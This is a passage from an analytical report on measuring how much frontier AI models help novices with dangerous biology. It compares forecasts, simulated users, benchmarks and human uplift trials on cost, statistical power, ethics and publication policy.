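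*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that about half of the conversations from a new simulator, UserLM-2.0, both stayed on task and sounded natural, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator. This makes realistic conversations easier to produce, but it doesn't show that the simulated users succeed and fail where real people would.

Simulating the control arm as well would avoid recruiting anyone, but the two arms might then contain different kinds of people. Telling the model that its character has an AI assistant might change what sort of person it plays, perhaps to someone younger or better with computers. For this reason, *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that a simulated experiment is really an observational study.

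Simulated users can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested simulations against a known finding that people disclose more personal information when they have explicit control over it. Some of the simulations showed the opposite. The study concludes that simulated users can suggest what might go wrong but cannot reliably estimate the size of an effect, which an uplift estimate requires.

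### What each method needs from people

| Method | Human data needed | Closest check so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expert forecasts | Experts' time, and trial results to score them against | One laboratory trial, where the median forecast for the AI arm was about five times too high |
| Risk models | Crime data and dozens of estimates from each expert | Simulated experts compared with human experts on one scenario of nine |
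| Simulated users | Real conversations for training, and a control arm | New questions from the same study that supplied the training data |

None of the three methods (forecasting, the trained simulator and the risk models) has reliably predicted uplift on tasks it was not fitted to. Forecasters have come closest to a fair test, because they had to predict the result of a new trial in the relevant field. Most overestimated the effect. The trained simulator made better predictions, but it predicted a different quantity and was tested under nearly the same conditions as its training. Nobody has compared the risk models' estimates of uplift with a trial.

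Researchers could test forecasts, stage-by-stage estimates and simulated novices in the next large trial by recording each method's predictions before it starts. METR recommends this for forecasts in its account of the laboratory trial. A single trial would not validate any of the methods, for the same reason that one drug trial cannot validate a surrogate endpoint. But it could show which method was least accurate and whether any of them did better than the tier score alone.

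## Cost, speed and statistical precision

Money is not the main obstacle to running more uplift trials, despite their reputation for being expensive. METR estimates that the Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. It also estimates the cost of two model-only tests that use biology questions. The Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, about a fifth as much as the trial, and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, about one and a half times as much.

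The comparison comes from someone who helped run the trial and wants more such trials, and it leaves out the cost of repetition. Specialists do most of the work on a model-only test before anyone uses it. After that, Pencharz and colleagues note, such tests are cheap to run. RAND's rerun of its cyber exercises with an agent cost less than $20 in model fees. A second laboratory trial would need new participants and another eight weeks. Active Site paid its 153 participants by the hour, and they attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total.

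A repeat would still be cheaper than the first trial, because most of the costs are fixed. METR's author thinks staff are the scarcer resource, especially people who can manage the operation. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks began.

### When a cheap test stops ruling out danger

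Until 2025, developers could point to biology tests on which their models did worse than experts and argue that the models were unlikely to add much danger. That argument fails once a model passes the expert baseline. But a high score doesn't prove that novices benefit, so developers learn little from rerunning the test on a stronger model.

METR argues that models saturate most benchmarks within months, which changes the cost comparison with trials. If a $2.9 million test can rule out danger for one year, that year of reassurance costs $2.9 million. Two trials a year at the full price of the first would cost $3.8 million. The Virology Capabilities Test is cheaper but gave almost no such reassurance, because it came out in April 2025 and METR says models began to outperform biology experts early that year.

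Developers can still use a test that models have passed to compare two models' knowledge. But to rule out danger again, they need a harder test and must redo much of the work. Pencharz and colleagues needed several rounds of changes before their automated grader's scores agreed well with experts' scores, and little of that work carried over to new tasks.

Another response is to run a small trial. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes one that followed models' mastery of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the computer analyses in scientific papers. Five people worked on 20 papers, with or without an AI agent, and the agent saved a statistically significant amount of time. But all five were co-authors of the study, and the sample was too small to show whether the benefit varied between scientific fields. A trial this small can detect a large effect on short, repeatable tasks, but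 it could not have replaced eight weeks of laboratory work.

### Models arrive faster than results

According to METR, developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The AI arm received one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, only four days before the trial ended.

The results came out six months later, on 18 February 2026. By then, developers had released newer models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that four laboratories released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI then released new models within minutes of each other on 5 February. RAND's cyber trial had a similar problem, because it took Aguirre and colleagues from September 2025 to January 2026 to run.

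A model can also change during a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One reported that a model had started refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers. The trial would then give a clear result for that version, but it might be out of date by the time the results appeared. Active Site instead gave its participants new models as they came out, so its result applies to a changing mix of models.

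Model-only tests fit the release schedule much better, but the schedule can affect their quality too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testers often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. In their reporting standard, they ask developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a new trial has the same control rate as Active Site's, with 6.6% of participants completing the core tasks without AI. Let p0 be that rate, p1 the rate with AI, and p̄ the average of the two. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of reporting one, in either direction, when none exists. The usual normal approximation gives the number of people needed in each arm:

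n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1))]² / (p1 − p0)²

The last column of the table uses a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects.

| Rise from 6.6% | People per arm, 5% false alarms | People per arm, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 84 | 142 |
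| 10 points | 160 | 272 |
| 5 points | 520 | 880 |

An effect a third as large needs about six times as many people. At 520 per arm, a repeat of the Active Site trial would involve 1,040 people and about 162,000 hours of laboratory sessions. The stricter threshold would require even more participants, and I doubt it suits safety testing. It makes false alarms less likely, but for a given number of participants it also makes a real danger easier to miss.

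Active Site had 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm. By the same approximation, that gave it about a 76% chance of detecting a 15-point rise and a 19% chance of detecting a 5-point one. The researchers had planned for a rise of about 22 points, which they would have had 90% power to detect with about 75 people per arm on their one-sided test.

Once a trial is over, the confidence interval is a better guide than power to what a null result rules out. Completion rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it give a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. This is strong evidence against a 15-point rise but is compatible with a 5-point rise, or 50 more successes per thousand people who tried. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a risk ratio with an upper limit of 2.62, which would allow a slightly larger rise of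 about 11 points if the true control rate were exactly 6.6%.

Many uplift studies are smaller than this one. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, split evenly between two arms, is large enough to detect a rise of about 20 percentage points from a control rate of 6.6%.

Researchers can detect differences more easily with the same number of people by measuring something that more of them achieve. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that its trial could detect differences better on individual tasks, where success rates were closer to 50%. Detecting a 25% relative increase in the success rate takes about 200 people per arm if the control rate is 55%, as it was for cell culture, but about 4,000 if it is 6.6%. However, success at cell culture is itself only a proxy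 for finishing the whole job.

### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Testers can get a precise score from difficulty tiers much more cheaply than from a human uplift trial. If a model has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, the margin of error on its average score is about 3 percentage points with ten runs per task and about 1 point with 100 runs per task.

More runs don't make the tasks more representative. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, every run gives the same score. A different set of 100 tasks from the same field could still give a score about 10 points higher or lower. Only adding tasks would reduce this error.

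More runs or tasks would not show how much of the model's ability a novice can use. A tier score of 80% is compatible with anything from no uplift to a very large uplift under the earlier formula, even if the score is known to the nearest percentage point. A trial with 76 people per arm gives at least a rough estimate of uplift.

### Trials every six months

A METR proposal would combine the two designs. Developers would continue to run model-only tests on every release. About twice a year, researchers would run a detailed trial covering several models to check whether the tests still predict how much people benefit. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials.

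The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a trial shows that a model helps novices more than expected, a company that hosts the model can tighten its safeguards, but it can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. METR's author also says that the safeguards should be ready before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to develop. Otherwise, a company might have to withdraw the model or leave the danger in place while it builds them.

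The risk between trials must also be tolerable, and the gap must not be too long. In forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.4 percentage points higher if a trial found a fivefold uplift. If that extra risk were spread evenly over the year, missing such an uplift for six months would add about 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500. These forecasts are uncertain, and people would disagree about whether to accept that much risk for a widely useful technology.

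### How a calibration would work

Researchers would first run the model-only tests on the models used in the trial, with the same tools participants had. The trial would then measure uplift for those models. If novices' ability to use a model stayed the same, uplift would rise in proportion to the tier score, and developers could use that relation to estimate the next model's uplift.

Suppose a model with a tier score of 40% produces an uplift of 5 points in a trial, and a new model scores 60%. Scaling the uplift in proportion to the score gives an estimate of 7.5 points for the new model (5 × 60/40), and the trial's margin of error grows by the same factor. With 76 people per arm, the trial result would be 5 points give or take 9, so the estimate for the new model would run from −6 to 21 points. With 520 per arm, it would run from about 2 to 13. A developer could agree in advance to add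 safeguards, or start a trial early, if the upper end of this range passed a set limit. With small trials, the upper end might pass that limit for almost every new model.

A single trial can't show whether uplift rises in proportion to the score. That takes several pairs of scores and trial results. Two trials a year with one model each would produce only six pairs in three years. Testing several models in each trial would produce pairs faster, but only if each model had its own group of participants. Dividing Active Site's 153 people among three models and a control arm would leave about 38 in each group, enough to detect a rise of about 25 points.

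The METR piece also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting people and observe how they did as new models came out. They wouldn't have to set up a new trial for each new model, but they would have to keep recruiting control participants too.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested some cheaper sources of evidence. Companies often give a new product to some users before others, and researchers can compare the two groups if the order is unrelated to the users' skill. This could help measure uplift in ordinary work, though it would reveal little about dangerous tasks that few users attempt. AI agents could also try a trial's tasks before people do, which might expose badly designed ones.

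### When a calibration expires

A calibration can become outdated in less than six months. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined handle badly written prompts better than earlier models did. Expert-written tests don't measure this improvement, so a calibration from 2025 would probably underestimate how much the newer models help novices.

Users change too. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected the same participants to perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with AI. A switch from chatbots to agents could suddenly change the relation between scores and uplift. It would therefore make sense to end a calibration when people begin using models in a new way, or when a new model scores well above the range covered by past trials, even if the next trial is months away. A calibration also stops working when models approach 100% on the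 test, because further improvements no longer change the score.

Using the previous model as the control arm in each trial can hide a gradual change. Four trials in a row might each find a rise of 4 percentage points in the share of novices who can do the task. No single result would look alarming, but in total 16 more novices in every hundred could do the task than at the start. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem. Keeping an internet-only arm in every trial would show the total rise.

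## Ethics of testing with people and without them

Running an uplift trial twice a year would mean bringing beginners into laboratories and giving some of them an AI that can answer dangerous questions. A model-only test avoids this, but its errors can harm people outside the test, who may face a danger it missed or lose useful help because of a false alarm.

### What an ethics board looks at

In the United States, most federally funded research on people needs approval from an institutional review board. The board checks that participants know what they are agreeing to and that the risks are reasonable given what researchers could learn. Advarra, a company that runs such boards, approved the Active Site trial, and the Los Alamos laboratory's own board approved its pilot. Participants in both studies gave written consent. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that the law may not require formal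 review of research without federal funding, but they recommend it anyway because it helps establish the work's legitimacy. Review may therefore be optional for an AI company that pays for its own trial.

In the ethics and confidentiality section of the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang and colleagues report that they told participants to keep personal information out of their notes and had them agree not to share the questions. The section doesn't mention a review board, though there may have been one.

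*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends telling participants that researchers will record their use of the AI, and checking that they understand. This matters because the monitoring can be extensive. Active Site, for example, logged participants' chats, searches and application use on the devices it supplied.

Another of the guidelines suggests offering the control group access to the AI after the study, so that they benefit too. This is a courtesy in most trials but a poor fit for misuse trials. At Active Site, it would have meant giving 76 more people an AI without its usual filters, for no research purpose. Researchers could offer the ordinary public version instead.

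Review boards protect the public much less than they protect participants. A federal rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* tells boards to weigh a study's risks against the importance of the knowledge it may produce, but says they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained". A board can therefore treat the discovery that a model helps novices as a benefit, but it is not supposed to treat possible misuse of that discovery as a risk.

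*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that review boards also consider people who are exposed to a study's risks without taking part, such as the family of someone in a vaccine trial. Boards would judge these risks by how likely, large and foreseeable they are, and by how closely they are connected to the research. A flatmate who catches an infection that a participant brought home from the laboratory would clearly count. A person attacked by a former participant years later is a harder case, because the harm could be enormous but is very unlikely and depends on the attacker's decision to commit a crime.

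SACHRP wants this duty limited and lets boards rely on other experts. Active Site had such experts on a biosafety committee and a ten-member advisory board that covered biosecurity, virology and national security.

A model-only test has no participants, so it would normally need no ethics review, even if its questions concern dangerous pathogens. SACHRP acknowledges a similar gap for studies that use only anonymous data, whose findings can still harm a community. The committee leaves that problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

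### Strangers, skills and unfiltered models

Active Site recruited through universities, social media and community events. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, applicants had to be adults with enough English to follow safety instructions and almost no laboratory experience. The trial excluded anyone who could not complete the safety training or refused to follow the rules. The published criteria don't include a background check. One worry is that such a trial offers free laboratory practice, and possibly an unfiltered AI, to anyone who applies.

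To limit this risk, the trial let participants use the models only during sessions and on its own devices. They worked with harmless materials, and the tasks were biologically unrelated to each other, so nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

Across both arms, 95 participants learned to keep human cells alive, but that is less than a tenth of 1% of the number of biology degrees that American universities award each year. Forty-two of the 95 learned the skill without AI, which suggests that access to a laboratory mattered more than access to a chatbot.

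The chance of recruiting someone dangerous was also small. If one person in a million would carry out a mass attack, as in the earlier example of novices and biologists, a random group of 153 would include such a person about once in 6,500 trials. But people choose to apply, and if the offer made would-be attackers a thousand times more common among participants than in the population, the chance would rise to about one in seven. The one-in-a-million rate and the thousandfold increase are both guesses, but they show why an interview and a basic background check would be sensible for a trial that advertises to the public and switches off safeguards.

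Stricter screening can make participants less representative of the attackers a study is meant to model. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies, and some interviewees warned against relying on employees or people with security clearance, who may know more about technology or biology than those attackers. The Los Alamos pilot used the laboratory's own employees, who are easier to vet and supervise than strangers. Employees may also find it harder to refuse a study run by their employer, which weakens their consent.

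Pay raises a related problem. Real attackers may be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying participants a fair hourly rate with bonuses for reaching milestones. They also warn that bonuses can tempt people to break a study's rules, which in a laboratory could be safety rules. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and told participants they could leave and still be paid for the time they had worked. This is a reasonable compromise, though the completion bonus still gives an uncomfortable participant a reason to stay.

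The choice to remove safeguards depends on whether the trial is meant to represent ordinary users or the worst case. Zhang and colleagues kept the safeguards on, which made their study easier to justify to the public but mixed refusals into their results.

### Safe tasks and what they leave out

Romero-Severson and colleagues rank safety as the most important feature of a laboratory task, ahead of its ability to reveal uplift and its resemblance to a real threat. They require harmless materials, safe instructions, and a task that stays safe even if a participant combines the materials in the wrong way, because beginners make mistakes that an expert would not expect. They also say that someone should watch participants at all times.

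Their task met this standard, but most of the control group could do it, so it was poor at revealing uplift. They suggest making such tasks harder by limiting time, leaving out some ingredients or mislabelling samples. Mislabelling seems to conflict with putting safety first, because a beginner in a laboratory has little to rely on except the labels. It would also deceive participants, and the *Principles and Guidelines* requires any deception to be approved by an ethics board and explained afterwards.

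Active Site staff ran a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second of four containment levels, and trained everyone before work began. The bigger safety measure was to divide the work into separate tasks. According to the trial's paper, this also limited what the results could show. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect one stage to the next, so even someone who finished every task might be unable to carry out a real project.

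These omissions could bias the estimate of uplift in either direction. If an AI is good at planning and organising, the estimate won't include the help it could give in the stages that the trial leaves out. But a real project also gives a novice more chances to fail at something the AI can't help with, so a trial without those stages would make the AI look more useful than it is.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this the "proxy task challenge" and suggest a way to measure how similar a safe task is to a dangerous one. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same set of dimensions and calculate the similarity between them. They would then check whether results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks. Only a task that explained more than about a quarter of the variation in those results (an R² above 0.25) would qualify as a stand-in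 for less similar tasks, including dangerous ones.

This would improve on choosing tasks by intuition, but the standard is low, since an R² of 0.25 means a correlation of only 0.5. The last step also remains untested, because researchers can check predictions from one safe task to another but can't ethically check the one that matters, the prediction for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to publish the similarity scores, but a public list of the harmless exercises that best prepare someone for a dangerous one could help an attacker.

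An uplift trial is also a proxy, because it tests real people on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. A model-only test leaves out the people, but it can cover the dangerous subject directly because nobody carries out the answers. If a model fails questions about a real threat and a trial finds no uplift on a harmless version of the work, the two results together are much more reassuring than either alone.

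### The trouble with secret tests

Testers who sort tasks by danger have to decide which steps stop most people and what a successful answer looks like. In biology, a detailed marking scheme for a dangerous procedure can come close to instructions for it. The task set therefore needs to be kept secret even though no participant is at risk. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of models' training data and away from human participants.

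But secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to find mistakes. They can't tell whether an "expert" question is really hard, whether the marking scheme rejects valid answers, or whether the test includes the steps that stop novices. The company that keeps these details private often profits if its model appears safe. As a warning, McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which exposed many patients to heart risks by obscuring worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

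STREAM, a standard for reports on biological and chemical tests, is meant to allow both secrecy and outside checks. Under its 28 criteria, developers should publish at least one sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary. They should say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test. They should also disclose serious disagreements about what the results mean.

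Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body makes a statement about them in the report. This works well if the outside body has the time and expertise to examine the test properly. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses only the reporting. A developer could therefore meet every criterion while describing a badly flawed test.

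The first version of STREAM also doesn't fully cover uplift trials. Provisional advice from McCaslin and colleagues for these trials includes reporting how researchers recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, whether safeguards were on and how large an effect the study could detect. The *Principles and Guidelines* go further and ask researchers to put anonymised data, study materials and AI prompts in public archives. That is good practice in most fields, but for a trial on dangerous biology it could mean publishing thousands of questions and the AI's answers.

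Controlled access is a better fit than public release. The reanalysis of Active Site's cloning task required the notebooks and chat records, but nobody had to post them online. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for study plans, in which government AI institutes would keep the plans in a restricted archive and independent reviewers would check the methods before the trial began.

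### Publishing the result

Even a paper with no laboratory details can be an *information hazard*, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm or encourage them to try. Zhang and colleagues accept that their paper is one kind, an *attention hazard*, because it draws attention to a danger by reporting that people with little training can use an AI to match specialists on some biology tests.

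They defend publication under the principle of "informed openness". In their view, withholding the result would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to manage it and slow work on rules, training and access controls. They say they left out anything that would work as instructions and reported mainly combined results.

There is a reasonable case against publishing. The paper reports that most participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, which might encourage someone who had assumed the models would refuse. It also names the models and describes which habits went with higher scores. Much of the benefit didn't require a public paper, because governments and AI companies could have acted on a private briefing.

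On balance, publication seems justified. Companies had already announced that their models did well on biology tests, so the news would not have surprised an attacker who followed the subject. Publication also let outsiders check the work. Officials who received only a private summary might have mistaken the odds ratio in the abstract for a ratio of success rates. That judgment would change if a paper identified a specific step at which people succeed only with AI's help.

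A finding of little uplift can also do harm if people trust it too much, as many readers did with Active Site's main result before the reanalysis.

The final decision on whether to publish a trial's results should rest with people who have no stake in the models, because a company could use a risk review to suppress an embarrassing result by calling it an information hazard. Active Site's advisory board assessed the risks of publishing its trial and approved a public paper. Two of the board's ten members represented funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies. The paper discloses this and states that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

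### Who pays when a score is wrong

If a model scores low but is dangerous, the people harmed may never have used it. Unlike trial participants, they didn't consent, can't withdraw, and aren't paid. If a model scores high but isn't dangerous, the resulting restrictions harm legitimate users. A scientist may lose help with an experiment on a dangerous virus, and patients may wait longer for a treatment. Those losses are hard to see because nobody knows what the scientist would have discovered. There appears to be no published estimate of how much research such restrictions have delayed.

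A simple formula shows how to weigh the two errors. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the harm from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, and C the harm from restricting a safe one. Restricting the model does less expected harm if

q · L > (1 − q) · C

If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should restrict the model whenever q, the probability that it is dangerous, is above about 2%. A high tier score can therefore justify safeguards even though it is weak evidence of uplift. The formula assumes that restrictions work, and it does not account for fairness, so a small loss to each of a million researchers counts the same as a catastrophe for a few thousand people if the totals match.

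Vaccaro and colleagues also think that missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, so they would reduce the chance of missing a real effect from the usual 20% to 5%, the same as the chance of a false alarm. If missing a danger is much worse, even a 5% chance of doing so is lenient.

With this extra protection for the public, a trial would need about 264 people in each arm instead of 160 to detect a 10-point rise from Active Site's control rate.

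The harm done by a false alarm depends partly on how the safeguards are designed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. But a wrong answer would be much worse than a refusal for a legitimate scientist flagged by mistake. A scientist who is refused can ask a colleague, while one who gets a convincing false answer may waste months on it or have an accident. A company that used an uncertain tier score to decide who gets false answers would expose its own customers to that risk.

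### When a trial is unnecessary, and when skipping it is wrong

Exposing people to risk in a trial is hard to justify if the result could not change any decision. A trial adds little when a model fails easy versions of the necessary steps despite a serious effort to draw out its best performance. It also adds little when an AI agent can do the harmful work alone, because the danger no longer depends on what a novice can do with advice. And if a company will keep strict safeguards whatever the trial finds, the trial can't make the company's users safer. Anthropic gave a similar reason for omitting uplift trials on some of its models.

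The last argument is weaker than it looks, because others can use the result. A trial on one company's model can show whether tier scores predict uplift for other companies' models. It might also show that the safeguards are stricter than necessary, which a company that has already made its decision would not learn without the trial.

Running a trial can be wrong as well as unnecessary. If the only informative task would teach participants to make something dangerous, researchers shouldn't run the trial, however useful the answer would be. A trial that is too small is also hard to defend, because it takes people's time and exposes them to some risk without answering the question. Worse, others may cite its null result as proof of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to say "safe" only if the data rule out every effect large enough to matter, and they give a fivefold increase in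 success as an example. By that standard, Active Site's result was reassuring about the models of mid-2025. But the trial couldn't rule out a doubling, which could also matter if enough people tried.

The case for a trial is strongest when a company wants to release a capable model with weak safeguards because it believes novices couldn't make use of it. A model-only test can't support that belief, because it is a claim about people. Releasing the model without a trial in effect experiments on the public without their consent, and without a control group. A company that hosts its model can avoid most of the months of delay that critics of trials usually object to, by releasing it with strong safeguards and relaxing them if the trial finds little uplift. A company that publishes the model's weights doesn't have that option, so it should have the trial evidence before release.

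Skipping a trial can also be unfair to legitimate users. Strict limits on biology questions are a sensible response to a high score for the first few months after a release. But if a company keeps them for years without checking whether novices benefit, the limits keep hurting researchers and patients to guard against a danger that nobody has confirmed. A well-run trial with harmless materials poses little risk to its participants by comparison, and they are the only people affected who can refuse.
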